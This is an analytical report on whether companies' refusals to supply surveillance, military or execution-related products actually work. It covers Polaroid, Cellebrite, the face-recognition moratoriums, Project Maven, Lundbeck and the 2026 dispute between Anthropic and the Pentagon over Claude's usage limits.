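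On 22 October 1970 Polaroid said it would stop selling any product that the South African government might use "directly or indirectly" in its apartheid programme, according to The Harvard Crimson's *Polaroid Stops Selling Its Film Products To South Africa* (1970). It also sent four men to investigate Frank & Hirsch, its South African distributor. Their visit led to the "Polaroid Experiment", a one-year scheme to improve pay and conditions for the distributor's black workers (Jones, *Polaroid Revolutionary Workers Movement*). Polaroid banned all sales to the government, including the army and police, but kept Frank & Hirsch as its distributor.

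The ban covered resale, so its wording left no obvious loophole. But Polaroid depended on Frank & Hirsch to obey it, and a pack of film carries no record of who used it. The workers' movement saw this weakness early. Science for the People's *Polaroid Fires Workers* called the company's refusal "just a ruse" because it was still supplying the distributor. By then Polaroid had dismissed Hunter. Williams had also left, though the company said he had resigned.

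In 1977 Robert Lenzner, a reporter for the Boston Globe, discovered that Frank & Hirsch had been selling Polaroid film to the South African government for passbooks, against Polaroid's policy. On 21 November Polaroid cut all business ties with South Africa, becoming the first major American firm to leave the country for political reasons, according to GBH's *Robert Lenzner uncovers the Polaroid scandal in South Africa*. Its managers denied having known about the sales.

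That denial may be true, but it is a weak defence, because Polaroid knew in 1970 that its distributor sold to the government, and its own employees had warned that a ban would fail while the distributor kept its supplies. It is unclear when the forbidden sales began, so they may have continued for up to seven years. Once they became public, Polaroid had little choice but to leave the whole market instead of refusing one customer, because it couldn't supply Frank & Hirsch's private customers without trusting Frank & Hirsch.

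Polaroid's refusal had some influence even while refused customers were still obtaining its products. *The World Is Watching* (2006), a history of the episode, argues that Polaroid's experiment led other American companies to question their presence in South Africa and inspired student campaigns for universities to divest.

### Cellebrite in China and Hong Kong

Cellebrite is an Israeli company whose Universal Forensic Extraction Device (UFED) connects to a seized phone, bypasses its lock and copies its contents. The company has about 5,300 law enforcement clients in about 100 countries, according to Statewatch's *EU and UK spent millions on Israeli phone cracking tech despite risks* (2026).

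On 7 October 2020 Cellebrite (2020) announced that it would immediately stop selling to customers in Hong Kong and China. The company attributed the decision to a change in US regulations, so the withdrawal may not have been fully voluntary. But activists had been pressing Cellebrite to leave since Joshua Wong, a leader of the Hong Kong protests, said that police had used the company's technology on his phone.

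Chinese police kept buying Cellebrite's phone crackers. The Intercept's *Chinese Police Kept Buying Cellebrite Phone Crackers* (2021) reported that one week after the announcement, a government procurement notice showed that police in Guangxi had bought UFED 4PC, a version that runs on an ordinary computer. A reseller in Shenzhen wrote on its website that it had delivered the same software to border guards in Tibet in November and shown them how to extract WeChat messages. In April 2021, another reseller won the right to maintain and update a UFED device owned by police in Wenzhou.

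Cellebrite did not respond to these findings specifically. It said customers in countries it had left no longer received support or licence renewals, and that its resellers were under the same restrictions. The earliest purchases could have come from stock resellers already held, in which case Cellebrite may have stopped its own shipments as promised. Existing stock is a weaker explanation for the software updates half a year later.

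In May 2021 a Beijing reseller advised customers to keep their Cellebrite devices disconnected from the internet so that they would not become unusable, and promised to update them offline. The reseller evidently believed that Cellebrite could disable the devices remotely.

Chinese police had good reason to buy through resellers. Daniel Sprick, a legal scholar who studies Chinese policing, told The Intercept that Chinese academic writing presented UFED as the benchmark, and that domestic producers apparently couldn't yet come close to it.

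### Cellebrite in Russia and Belarus

On 18 March 2021 Cellebrite (2021) announced that it would also stop selling to Russia and Belarus. This decision was more clearly voluntary, since the company's lawyers later said that no legal authority had required it. *Russia still using Israeli tech to hack detainees’ cellphones* (Yaron, 2022), an investigation for the Israeli newspaper Haaretz, quoted their letter. Documents that Russia's Investigative Committee had put online showed that it was still using UFED on the phones of people it arrested. When Yaron asked whether Cellebrite had remotely disabled the devices, the lawyers did not answer, but said that the company had no information about any use in Russia.

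The Citizen Lab's *Russia Breaks Into Human Rights Activist’s Phone With Cellebrite* (June 2026) provides the most detailed evidence. The Citizen Lab, a research group at the University of Toronto, examined an iPhone 12 that Russian authorities had taken from opposition activist Andrey Pivovarov after his arrest on 31 May 2021. An iPhone records an identifier for computers that connect to it by cable. On 17 June 2021, three months after Cellebrite's announcement, Pivovarov's phone connected to a computer whose identifier the researchers had previously linked to Cellebrite. A Russian interior ministry report, which Pivovarov received during the prosecution, also named UFED 4PC as the tool its experts had used.

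Cellebrite's chief marketing officer, David Gee, replied that any use in Russia after March 2021 was "entirely unauthorized" and that the old hardware would now be incompatible with modern phones (full reply in Gee 2026, *Response Requested*). The incompatibility is plausible in 2026, because phone makers keep changing their security and extraction tools need updates to keep up. But it has little bearing on June 2021, when the Russian police could still open an iPhone 12, a model then less than a year old.

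It is also uncertain whether the equipment later became obsolete. Access Now's *Russia used Cellebrite tool to jail activist* (2026) cites a 2024 investigation by First Department, a Russian human rights group, which suggested that officials may have obtained software updates years after Cellebrite's withdrawal. These investigations concerned Russia and do not establish whether the authorities in Belarus also kept using their devices.

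Cellebrite's difficulty was partly technical. The company says on an undated web page that since March 2021 it has been able to disable a UFED when its licence expires, provided the device is connected to the internet. The Citizen Lab notes that Cellebrite's systems have historically had an offline mode, and that much of UFED keeps working long after updates end. A customer who expects to be cut off can therefore keep using the device by disconnecting it from the internet.

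Cellebrite says it is moving all customers to annual subscriptions, under which a device will stop working as soon as its licence runs out. This should be a better control than a remote switch, because a device can check an expiry date without contacting the vendor. A refused customer could still use the device for up to a year, and perhaps longer if they could tamper with its clock.

Leaked units can also help a competitor. In 2015 Cellebrite alleged in a US court filing that Oxygen Software, a Russian company, had obtained an unauthorised copy of UFED and used it to work out how Cellebrite disabled the screen locks on Samsung and LG phones. Cellebrite did not pursue the case, so no court tested the claim. If the claim is true, the leaked copy gave a Russian supplier part of what it needed to build a substitute.

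### The suspension in Serbia

Serbia was a permitted Cellebrite customer, so the abuses there involved misuse of the product rather than leakage to a refused customer. In December 2024 Amnesty International reported that Serbian authorities had used Cellebrite's tool to unlock the phones of activists and journalists without authorisation. On 16 December Cellebrite (2024) said it was investigating. Nine days later the authorities detained a student activist, and Amnesty later found they had used the tool on the student's phone too, according to SHARE Foundation (2025), a Serbian digital rights group.

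On 25 February 2025 Cellebrite said it had decided to "stop the use of our products by the relevant customers". This went further than its earlier withdrawals, which it had described as ending sales and services. But the company did not name the customers or explain how it had stopped them. If the devices in Serbia could run offline, as older ones could, the suspension may have depended on the police choosing to comply. Amnesty International's *Serbia* (2025) called for all exports of such technology to Serbia to stop until the country had effective and independent oversight.

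### How far these cases apply to AI

An AI model that its developer can't recall once deployed, such as Claude Gov, is much like an old UFED. The AI case is worse for the vendor because a phone-unlocking tool loses value quickly as phones change, while a language model that can sort intercepted messages today will sort them just as well in three years, even if newer models do it better.

Hosted models are easier to control because resellers hold no stock of them. But a reseller that manages accounts for its own clients can hide a refused buyer about as well as Frank & Hirsch did.

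### Cloud services for companies that supply the police

In 2020, after the pauses on face recognition, journalists pointed out that Microsoft and Amazon still supplied cloud services to companies that sold surveillance tools to police. Whether this broke the pauses depends on which services those companies were renting.

If a supplier's software sends each photograph to Rekognition and shows the matches to a detective, the police are getting the refused product through a partner, which is leakage. Amazon's moratorium probably forbids this, because the clause covers "use" by police departments and the detective is effectively using Rekognition. Microsoft's 2020 promise is weaker here because it concerned sales to police departments, which, read literally, do not include sales to a software company.

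If the supplier wrote its own face recognition software and only rents servers and storage from Amazon or Microsoft, the arrangement falls outside both pauses, because neither company promised to withhold computing power. It isn't leakage either, since the police are getting another company's product. In effect, the company that refused to sell face recognition would be earning money from a substitute.

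These cloud services are best considered outside the pause because Amazon's and Microsoft's statements did not cover them. A defender of the companies could also argue that a cloud provider, like a landlord, is not responsible for every customer's business, and that inspecting customers' software would intrude on the many who have nothing to do with the police. This argument has some merit, but it is weaker. The companies could forbid selling face recognition to the police in their terms, and they would not need to inspect much software because companies that sell it to the police usually advertise the fact.

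The moratoriums restrained what Amazon and Microsoft sold under their own names, but did much less to restrain police face recognition that ran on their servers. This gap reduces how much the pauses achieved, though *Understanding bias in facial recognition technologies* (Leslie, 2020) listed "Big Tech moratoria" among the signs that critics were "playing a major role" in reining in the technology.

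### Who finds the breaches

Outsiders brought to light all four of the breaches for which there is good evidence.

| Breach | Who revealed it | Main evidence | Time from breach to publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| Polaroid film sold for South African passbooks | Robert Lenzner of the Boston Globe | Newspaper investigation | Up to 7 years |
| UFED sold to Chinese police | The Intercept | Procurement notices and resellers' posts | 10 months from the first known purchase |
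| UFED used by Russia's Investigative Committee | Yaron, drawing on work by a lawyer and exiled journalists | The agency's own documents | Probably less than a year |
| UFED used on Pivovarov's iPhone | The Citizen Lab | Traces on the phone and an interior ministry report | 5 years |

Polaroid employees did raise the alarm, but about the passbook business in general and before the ban existed. Microsoft's case was similar in that its 2025 review of Israeli surveillance confirmed what journalists had already published.

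This record probably understates what vendors find. A company that catches a reseller breaking the rules can end the contract and has little reason to tell anyone. Cellebrite says it routinely looks for unauthorised sales on eBay and has listings removed. But neither Polaroid nor Cellebrite publicly reported a breach of its refusal before an outsider did.

Outsiders also needed luck to discover these cases. Chinese police departments published their purchases, and Russian prosecutors gave Pivovarov a document naming the tool and later returned the phone. Statewatch notes that phone-extraction tools leave minimal traces, so a government that kept the phone and published nothing could have used UFED for years without outsiders knowing. Cellebrite says it has voluntarily stopped selling to customers in more than 60 countries since 2020. Researchers have documented later purchases or use in only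 a handful of them, but they looked where they already suspected abuse, so their findings can't be used to estimate how common this is in the other countries.

Some breaches therefore probably go undetected, though nobody knows how many. Breaches involving hosted AI may be even harder for outsiders to detect. When an agency uses a language model to analyse a person's messages, the model leaves no trace on that person's phone, and the main records are on servers belonging to the agency, the reseller or the vendor.

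## Whether other suppliers replace the one that refuses

Even if a vendor prevents all leakage, a customer it refuses may be able to buy something similar from a rival. People who favour selling often argue that if one company does not sell, another will.

### The premises

The argument depends on five premises. Another supplier must exist and be willing to sell to this customer. Its product must be about as good for the customer's purpose as the one withheld, and must arrive without much delay. The last premise is the moral claim that only the outcome matters, so a vendor does nothing wrong by selling if its sale changes nothing.

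The four factual premises can each be partly true. If the substitute arrives late or works badly, the refusal reduces use without preventing it.

### Glover on "someone else will"

In a 1975 paper, *It Makes No Difference Whether or Not I Do It*, the philosopher Jonathan Glover examined the excuse that someone else will do the work anyway (Glover, 2003, Polish translation). One of his examples is a scientist who takes a job improving chemical weapons. The scientist agrees that it would be better if nobody did this work, but correctly points out that someone else would take the job. Glover also mentions that people defended British arms sales to South Africa in the same way. He observed that the excuse seems to justify far too much, since somebody will always be willing to work as a hired killer.

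The argument is still hard to rebut for anyone who judges acts by their consequences. Kagan (2011) explained in *Do I Make a Difference?* that such a view condemns an act only when the act makes a difference, and here it seems to make none. Asking "what if everyone did that?" doesn't help much. Glover drew on the philosopher David Lyons, who argued that the question must describe the act fully. If every scientist took a weapons research job only when an equally qualified person would otherwise take it, the same research would get done.

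Glover gave more weight to the side effects of refusing. A scientist who refuses can do useful research instead, can make weapons work less respectable among colleagues, and can campaign against it without seeming hypocritical. A refusal may also contribute to what Glover called a spiral, in which the number of people who act a certain way affects how others act later. But he conceded that side effects sometimes favour taking the job, for example if the scientist is obscure, has a large family to support and can't find other work.

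The argument that one refusal encourages others is probably stronger for a large company than for one scientist, because rivals, employees and legislators pay attention to what large companies do. IBM's exit from face recognition may have made it easier for Amazon and Microsoft to announce their own limits that week. In a passage quoted by Stafforini, Glover wrote that acts of moral independence "help to create a climate where social pressures are less". Companies can also encourage each other to drop limits, as when OpenAI, Meta and Google loosened their military policies one after another.

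The reply based on complicity rejects the moral premise. Glover called it the Solzhenitsyn principle, after the Russian novelist's statement that lies might come into the world, and even dominate it, but not through him. Bernard Williams defended a related idea with a story about a traveller who finds soldiers about to shoot 20 captives. If the traveller shoots one, the soldiers will free the rest. Williams thought it was not obvious that the traveller should accept, because people who treat their own moral revulsion as a mere inconvenience lose their integrity. Glover objected that other people would die so that the traveller could avoid killing, and that we can admire someone's horror of killing and still think it led to the wrong decision.

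This disagreement matters most when all the factual premises hold. If the police would make the same searches with another company's software, a vendor that accepts the Solzhenitsyn principle still has a reason to refuse, while Glover would look for a side effect. The reply from delay is that the substitute will not arrive at once, so it avoids the disagreement. Even a few months' delay can be valuable if it gives legislators time to write rules, which was Amazon's stated aim in 2020.

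A vendor might also say that its share of the harm is too small to matter. Glover answered this with a story about 100 bandits who each take one bean from each of 100 villagers' bowls. No bandit harms any villager noticeably, but together they take every villager's lunch. He concluded that each bandit is responsible for a hundredth of the harm. Pomona College's *Making No Difference* (2021) explains this rule as the principle of divisibility. The principle applies when many suppliers each add a little to a customer's surveillance, but it does not answer the replacement argument, in which the total stays the same whoever sells.

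### A worked example

The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose a police force would use a vendor's product to make 1,000 face searches a month for 24 months, or 24,000 in total. The vendor refuses to sell. The force has a 90 percent chance of finding a substitute after four months, but the substitute supports only 800 searches a month.

If the force finds another supplier, it makes 800 searches in each of the remaining 20 months, or 16,000 in total. The chance of that is 90 percent, so expected use is 0.9 × 16,000, or 14,400 searches. Even with a replacement this likely, the refusal reduces expected use by 9,600 searches, or 40 percent, from the 24,000 the force would otherwise have made.

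| Reason for the reduction | Calculation | Searches avoided |
|---|---|---|
| Four months without a product | 4 × 1,000 | 4,000 |
| The substitute supports fewer searches | 20 × 200 | 4,000 |
| The force may find no substitute | 10% of 16,000 | 1,600 |
| Total | | 9,600 |

Delay and lower capacity account for most of the reduction. Delay matters less over a longer period. Over five years, the original product would support 60,000 searches and the substitute would support an expected 40,320, or 33 percent fewer.

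A refusal can reduce the number of searches and still increase harm. Suppose the refusing vendor makes its customers check every match carefully, so that only one search in 1,000 leads the police to the wrong person. Its product would cause 24 such errors in 24,000 searches over two years. If the substitute has weaker safeguards and causes errors twice as often, 14,400 searches would produce about 29 errors. The refusal would then reduce searches by 40 percent but increase errors by 20 percent.

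The break-even point is 24,000 divided by 14,400, or about 1.67. Refusing therefore increases harm if the substitute is over 67 percent more harmful per search, or over 49 percent if the comparison covers five years. A careful vendor can argue on this basis that refusing would make things worse, which is a more serious objection than that it would make no difference. The example also leaves out the benefits of searches, such as solving crimes, and a refusal would prevent some of those benefits.

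### Police face recognition after June 2020

Police had other suppliers of face recognition well before IBM, Amazon and Microsoft announced their limits. Pisani noted in an Associated Press article in May 2021 that most police departments bought it from lesser-known firms. The three companies had few known police customers, so most departments had nothing to replace when the companies withdrew.

Clearview AI, the best known of the other suppliers, collects photographs from public websites, including social media, and lets investigators search them. Many public employees had tried it before the pauses. BuzzFeed News' *A Government Watchdog May Have Missed Clearview AI Use* describes how reporters, using company data from before June 2020, asked 1,803 publicly funded American bodies whether their staff had used Clearview.

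The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, surveyed 42 agencies with law enforcement staff about their use of face recognition. In June 2021 it reported that 20 had used the technology, 10 of them through Clearview, according to Defense One's *20 Federal Agencies Used Face-Recognition Tech in 2019-20* (2021). The data ended in March 2020, three months before the pauses. BuzzFeed News found signs that GAO had missed Clearview use at five more agencies.

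Two months later GAO reported that 18 of 24 agencies had used the technology in 2020, and Biometric Update's *US federal agencies plan to increase facial recognition use, GAO report says* added that more than 40 percent planned to use more of it by 2023. GAO's two reports covered different groups of agencies, and the later one included staff who only unlocked their work phones with their faces, so the reports are not evidence that use rose from 48 to 75 percent of agencies.

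GAO's *Facial Recognition Services* (2023) is more useful because it counts searches. Six law enforcement agencies made about 63,000 searches between October 2019 and March 2022, or about 69 a day. About 44,000 used Clearview, and the other 19,000 were FBI searches through Thorn, a service for finding sexually exploited children. The true total was higher because Thorn recorded only the latest search for each photograph. In addition, neither the FBI nor Marinus Analytics counted the searches that FBI staff made with Marinus's anti-trafficking tool. A seventh agency, US Customs and Border Protection, had no figures.

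None of the services that GAO listed belonged to Amazon, IBM or Microsoft. But Thorn and Marinus were among the organisations that Amazon had allowed to keep using Rekognition. GAO did not name the software their services used, so some of the FBI's searches may have used Rekognition.

Federal agents kept using face recognition after the pauses, but this is weak evidence that other firms replaced the three companies. All seven agencies had started using these services by August 2019, before the pauses. GAO gave only totals for the 30 months, which can't show whether searches rose after June 2020. Even if they did, the pauses may not have been the cause, since Clearview was already spreading. A better test would compare police forces that had used Rekognition with similar forces that had not, month by month, before and after Amazon's announcement.

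GAO's findings are stronger evidence of how easily police could find a supplier. Staff at three agencies had used free trial accounts without their headquarters knowing, and an investigator who can open one does not need to wait four months for a substitute.

For some purposes, Clearview was also more powerful than the product Amazon withdrew. A police force using Rekognition had to supply its own photographs, such as mug shots, while Clearview provided more than 30 billion images by 2023. A force that switched could search for people it had never arrested, but a larger database tends to return more wrong matches. It is unclear how many forces switched, but if many did, Amazon's pause may have increased the harm it was meant to reduce, as in the second part of the worked example.

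Clearview is still expanding. It has a prototype that could follow a face match with automated research on the person's background and associates (Kimery, 2026, *Clearview AI prototype points to next phase of facial recognition*). In 2026 the US Bureau of Indian Affairs, where Clearview's service had already been running for months, sought six accounts for missing-person investigations without inviting competing bids (Kimery, 2026, *Clearview AI operational at BIA months before new facial recognition procurement*). By not inviting other bids, the bureau was in effect saying that no other product would do, so a refusal by Clearview would probably restrict the police much more than Amazon's did.

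Outsiders often can't see who supplies an agency. The FBI's published list of AI uses grew from 19 in 2024 to 50 in 2025. Five of the new projects generate leads partly from suggested face or other biometric matches. But the list often leaves out the vendors, according to Biometric Update's *FBI’s AI, biometrics boom is accelerating, but paperwork isn’t keeping up*.

### Project Maven after Google

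Project Maven is a better test of replacement, because the Pentagon was already using Google's work when the company decided in 2018 not to renew its contract. About nine months later, by March 2019, the defence start-up Anduril had a Maven contract, according to Engadget's *Palmer Luckey's firm wins Pentagon drone AI contract* (2019). Data Center Dynamics reported that Microsoft began work on Maven in 2019 and earned about $30 million, and that Amazon began in 2020 and earned about $20 million. AI News (2019) cited a report that Palantir had also joined.

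Palantir became Maven's main contractor. *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, says the ceiling on the company's contract passed $1 billion in May 2025. The company's software now combines data from many sources, suggests which weapon to use against a target and lets an operator order the strike. In March 2026 the deputy defence secretary decided to give the system its own long-term place in the Pentagon's budget.

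Palantir and Anduril may not simply have "taken over" from Google. Poulson points out in *Pentagon certified Palantir as only supplier for artificial intelligence targeting tool* that Maven also uses satellite images and social media, and that public records do not show what Amazon and Microsoft still do for it. Google's exit evidently did not stop the programme, though it may have delayed the work on drone footage. Even a delay of several months would matter little to a programme that is now nine years old.

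Palantir would be harder to replace than Google was. The Pentagon justified buying from Palantir without competition by saying that rival systems lacked dozens or even hundreds of the necessary data connections. Google left Maven when the project was about a year old, before the military had built so much around one supplier.

### Replacing Claude at the Pentagon

The Pentagon already had other AI suppliers when Anthropic refused its terms in early 2026. The previous July, it had given contracts to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI (Albon, 2025, *Pentagon taps four commercial tech firms to expand military use of AI*). OpenAI signed its agreement for classified networks on 27 February. By 2 March, the switch had been reported by Netzwoche, the Swiss trade magazine that published *US-Gericht stoppt Einstufung von Anthropic als Sicherheitsrisiko* (2026). Google signed two months after OpenAI,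 and by early May Nvidia, Microsoft and Amazon had also accepted similar terms, according to Fortune (2026). *Pentagon's ouster of Anthropic opens doors for small AI rivals* (Stone, 2026) reports that generals were also calling small AI companies.

Getting the new models to work took much longer than signing contracts. The Pentagon was still testing replacements in June, according to *The Pentagon Is Racing to Replace Anthropic's Claude* (Tech Times, 2026). *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) reports a September interview in which Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, said about 90 percent of the classified work had moved. The Pentagon had stopped using Claude by early October, about seven months after OpenAI signed. It missed its August target because so many systems contained Claude, according to *美 국방부·앤트로픽 갈등⋯'클로드' 퇴출* (정,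 2026), which cites the BBC. Michael had said in the spring that the Pentagon relied on a single AI vendor for this work and that connecting another model to classified systems took a lot of effort.

The military kept using Claude until replacements were ready, whereas the customer in the worked example goes four months without a product. The slow changeover therefore probably added to the military's work more than it reduced its capability.

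There is little evidence on how good the replacements are. Michael told reporters that users of Maven liked newer versions of ChatGPT "a lot better" than Claude and found xAI's Grok much faster, but as the Pentagon's negotiator he had a strong interest in saying so. Another official told Vincent that Claude at home could do in 20 minutes what took four hours on government systems. The official blamed restrictions on those systems, such as being unable to build agents, so the comparison is weak evidence of which model is better.

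### Execution drugs

Drug makers have had more success in restricting American prisons' supply of execution drugs. Most states that used lethal injection relied on the anaesthetic sodium thiopental. Hospira, its only American manufacturer, stopped making it in 2011. The Center for Public Integrity attributed this to controversy over executions, while The Hindu reported that Hospira had cited problems with raw materials. Britain had also banned exports of the drug for executions, according to a report quoted by Smithsonian Magazine.

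States quickly switched to pentobarbital, a sedative. Twelve states had used it to execute 47 people by spring 2012, the Center for Public Integrity reported. The drug's only provider, the Danish company Lundbeck, opposed its use in executions. Lundbeck wrote to prisons in 11 states asking them to stop, and by May 2011 none had replied, according to the Death Penalty Information Center.

In July 2011 Lundbeck announced that it would supply the drug only through a programme that refused prisons in states carrying out executions by injection. Nessuno tocchi Caino (2011), an Italian group opposed to the death penalty, reproduced the statement. Olsen and Bluestein reported in *Danes restrict US use of death penalty drug* that Lundbeck also demanded a signed promise from distributors not to supply such prisons. One distributor, Cardinal Health, then shipped the drug directly to medical facilities,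 which had to promise not to use or resell it for executions. When Akorn bought Lundbeck's rights to the drug that December, it agreed not to sell it for executions.

Many people doubted that Lundbeck's restrictions on pentobarbital would work. Lundbeck said it could not offer guarantees because it had never sold directly to prisons, according to the Death Penalty Information Center's *Pharmaceutical Company Restricts Access to Drug Used in U.S. Executions*. Amnesty International USA pointed out that some states already had the pentobarbital they needed. But the drug expires after about 18 months, so a stockpile could only postpone the shortage. In spring 2012, Oklahoma had more than 60 people on death row and enough of the drug for three more executions.

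The delays varied greatly between states. South Carolina's supply of execution drugs expired, and the state executed nobody between May 2011 and September 2024. Lawsuits over the electric chair and the firing squad caused part of that gap. The state obtained pentobarbital again only after passing a 2023 law that kept its suppliers secret.

Other states found substitutes sooner. By late 2013 Texas and Missouri were getting pentobarbital from compounding pharmacies, which mix drugs to order and so did not need Lundbeck's or Akorn's product. Florida and Oklahoma turned to midazolam, another sedative. In 2014 Oklahoma used it on Clayton Lockett, who groaned and struggled before dying about 43 minutes after the execution began. State investigators mainly blamed a badly placed intravenous line. In 2024 Alabama became the first state to execute someone with nitrogen gas.

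Critics of midazolam argue that it may leave prisoners able to feel pain. If they are right, the drug makers' refusals delayed or prevented some executions and made others crueller.

### Why the drug makers' refusal was harder to get around

| Refusal | Other suppliers | Whether they would sell | Time to a substitute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon: face comparison for police | Many, including Clearview AI | Yes, sometimes with free trials | None for agencies that already used one |
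| Google: Project Maven | Several | Yes | About nine months or less |
| Anthropic: two military uses of Claude | A few with comparable models | Yes | Days to a contract, about seven months to a full changeover |
| Lundbeck: pentobarbital for executions | No other maker at first | Compounding pharmacies eventually did | About two years in some states, more than a decade in South Carolina |

Prisons depended on very few manufacturers, and Lundbeck could control distribution because medical facilities accepted its conditions. The drug also expired, whereas a police force can keep using software for years if the vendor doesn't switch it off. The law made it harder for new suppliers to enter the market. In March 2012 a federal judge blocked imports of thiopental because regulators had let it into the country without following the required procedure. Governments and courts therefore helped cause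 a shortage that people often attribute to the companies alone.

Whether another supplier steps in depends on how much it wants the sale, as well as on how many suppliers there are. Only a few companies could offer the Pentagon a model comparable to Claude, but they wanted the business. Prisons bought so little pentobarbital that a drug maker lost almost nothing by refusing them, and selling to them could damage its reputation as a maker of medicines.

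Compounding pharmacies weakened drug makers' control over pentobarbital because they could make it without the manufacturer's consent. Open-weight models give customers refused by an AI company a similar option, although these models lag behind the best closed ones.

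## What happened when Anthropic refused the Pentagon's terms

In early 2026 the Pentagon had several AI suppliers to choose from, and Anthropic offered to help it move to another if the two sides could not agree. The government replaced Claude, but it also tried to bar Anthropic from all federal work and to stop defence contractors from doing any business with the company. Two courts have since ruled on these measures and reached opposite results, though they considered many of the same events.

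### From first use to the ultimatum

American intelligence and defence agencies began using Claude in 2024. The fullest account of what followed is the August 2026 ruling by Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, who relied mostly on emails and sworn statements that neither side disputed.

For about two years the Pentagon seems to have trusted Anthropic. A Pentagon agency vetted the company for 18 months before clearing it to support top-secret projects. In July 2025 the Pentagon gave Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. A month later the General Services Administration, which buys on behalf of federal agencies, arranged to offer Claude to all three branches of government. Throughout this period, Anthropic's terms for the Pentagon prohibited using its AI for lethal autonomous warfare or mass surveillance of Americans.

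The disagreement began in autumn 2025, when Anthropic and the Pentagon discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's AI platform for its staff. The Pentagon told Anthropic to drop every usage restriction and let the department and its contractors use Claude "for all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept two. From December, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the Pentagon's under secretary for research and engineering, Emil Michael, exchanged draft contract language by email.

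On 9 January 2026 Secretary of War Pete Hegseth issued a memorandum on AI strategy. He ordered officials to put the "any lawful use" language that the Pentagon had demanded of Anthropic into all the department's contracts for AI services. The order probably left Michael less room to compromise, because an exception for Anthropic would have given every other supplier a reason to ask for one.

By then the argument was becoming public. In January, Amodei published a long essay warning of "AI-enabled totalitarianism", and he discussed the subject with the New York Times on 12 February. News reports quoted Hegseth saying the Pentagon would not use models "that won't allow you to fight wars".

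Hegseth and Amodei met on 24 February. Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns "understandable", but said many other Pentagon vendors had never raised them. He gave the company until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept "all lawful uses". If it refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk and cut it off from the Pentagon, the Pentagon's partners and other agencies. He might instead use the Defense Production Act to make Anthropic supply Claude without the restrictions.

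Amodei refused in a public statement on 26 February. He accepted that the Pentagon, not private companies, makes military decisions, and said that Anthropic had never objected to a particular operation. But he said the company could not "in good conscience" give the Pentagon the access it wanted.

### Why Anthropic kept the two bans

*Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), the D.C. Circuit appeals court's ruling in the dispute, describes what autonomous warfare with Claude could involve. The model would identify a military target, decide that the conditions for attacking it had been met, and launch the weapon without human involvement. Anthropic told the Pentagon that Claude could not yet do this reliably enough, given how serious a mistake could be.

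Anthropic wanted the surveillance ban mainly because, as Amodei told Michael, AI "fundamentally changes what is possible" when a government watches its own citizens, and lawmakers had not written current laws with this in mind. An agency can lawfully collect many kinds of records that each reveal little, and a language model could combine them into detailed accounts of millions of people's lives.

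These two reasons imply different ending conditions. If Claude is not reliable enough for autonomous weapons, the ban should end when a later model is. Engineers could test for this, for example by measuring how often a model mistakes a civilian lorry for a military one. At the current pace of progress, a model might pass within a few years, even if the law doesn't change. But Anthropic doesn't appear to have named an error rate that would satisfy it, so outsiders could not tell when a model had met the condition. Axon's ethics board also gave no figure when it asked for "far greater accuracy" in face recognition.

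If the law has not caught up with AI surveillance, a better model makes the problem worse, because it can infer more from the same records. Only Congress or the courts can bring the law up to date, and Anthropic would have to wait for them, much as Microsoft has waited since 2020 for a national law on face recognition.

Anthropic also gave reasons for its limits that set no condition for ending them. It told the court that dropping the limits would contradict its "deeply held values". Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) reported that the company opposes domestic surveillance as a violation of fundamental rights. If that is the real objection, a new law authorising mass surveillance would not end Anthropic's ban on that use.

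| Ground | Ban it supports | What would end the ban |
|---|---|---|
| Claude is not reliable enough | Autonomous warfare, and to some extent surveillance, since Claude might collect more than the user intended | A model that passes a suitable test |
| The law was not written for AI | Mass surveillance | New legislation or court rulings |
| The use violates basic rights or the company's values | Mass surveillance, and perhaps autonomous warfare | A change of mind at Anthropic |

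The difference also affects how well an "any lawful use" clause addresses each concern. For weapons, the clause would let the Pentagon decide whether Claude was reliable enough, which is at least reasonable because the Pentagon tests models itself and knows more about combat than Anthropic does. The clause offers almost no reassurance about surveillance, because Anthropic's complaint was that the law permits too much.

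A compromise might therefore have been easier to reach on weapons than on surveillance. The two sides could have agreed to lift the weapons ban once Claude passed a test they had both approved. A compromise on surveillance would have required limits stricter than the law, which Hegseth's January order ruled out.

### The orders of 27 February

At 3:47 p.m. on 27 February, before the deadline expired, President Trump used a social media post to order every federal agency to "IMMEDIATELY CEASE" using Anthropic's technology. He gave the Pentagon and some other agencies six months to phase it out.

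A little over an hour later, Hegseth posted that he was directing the Pentagon to designate Anthropic a supply-chain risk. He added that no company doing business with the military could conduct "any commercial activity with Anthropic". Lin called this a secondary boycott, because it penalised companies for dealing with a third party. Taken literally, the ban would have stopped a firm that sold boots to the army from using Claude to answer customer emails.

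Civilian agencies complied quickly. The government's personnel office blocked Claude that day, and the Treasury and the housing finance regulator announced they were ending all use. State Department officials were told "to cancel everything with Anthropic ASAP". The agency that maintains the country's nuclear weapons told the company to stop work.

The Pentagon wrote its justification after Hegseth's post. Michael's four-page risk assessment is dated 2 March, one business day later, and Hegseth signed the formal designation on 3 March. Michael warned that Anthropic could disable Claude or change its behaviour during a military operation. He wrote that the risk grew when Anthropic insisted on its terms, and grew further when it behaved in an "increasingly hostile manner through the press". He also cited an Anthropic executive's question about Claude's use in an operation. Pentagon rules assign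 such assessments to the under secretary for intelligence, not to the official negotiating the contract.

On 4 March, two days after describing Anthropic as a hostile party, Michael was still negotiating. He emailed Amodei a new draft and wrote, "I think we are very close here."

### Two laws on supply-chain risk

Hegseth designated Anthropic under two statutes, and the company had to challenge them in different courts. It filed both cases on 9 March.

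| | 10 U.S.C. § 3252 | 41 U.S.C. § 4713 |
|---|---|---|
| Origin | Defence authorisation act for 2011 | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
| Who poses the risk | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| What that party may do | "Sabotage, maliciously introduce unwanted function, or otherwise subvert" a system | Sabotage, maliciously introduce unwanted function, extract data "or otherwise manipulate" a product |
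| What it protects | Military and intelligence systems | Information technology that federal agencies use |
| Notice to the supplier | Not required by the statute | Required beforehand, except in urgent cases |
| Court | Federal district court | D.C. Circuit |
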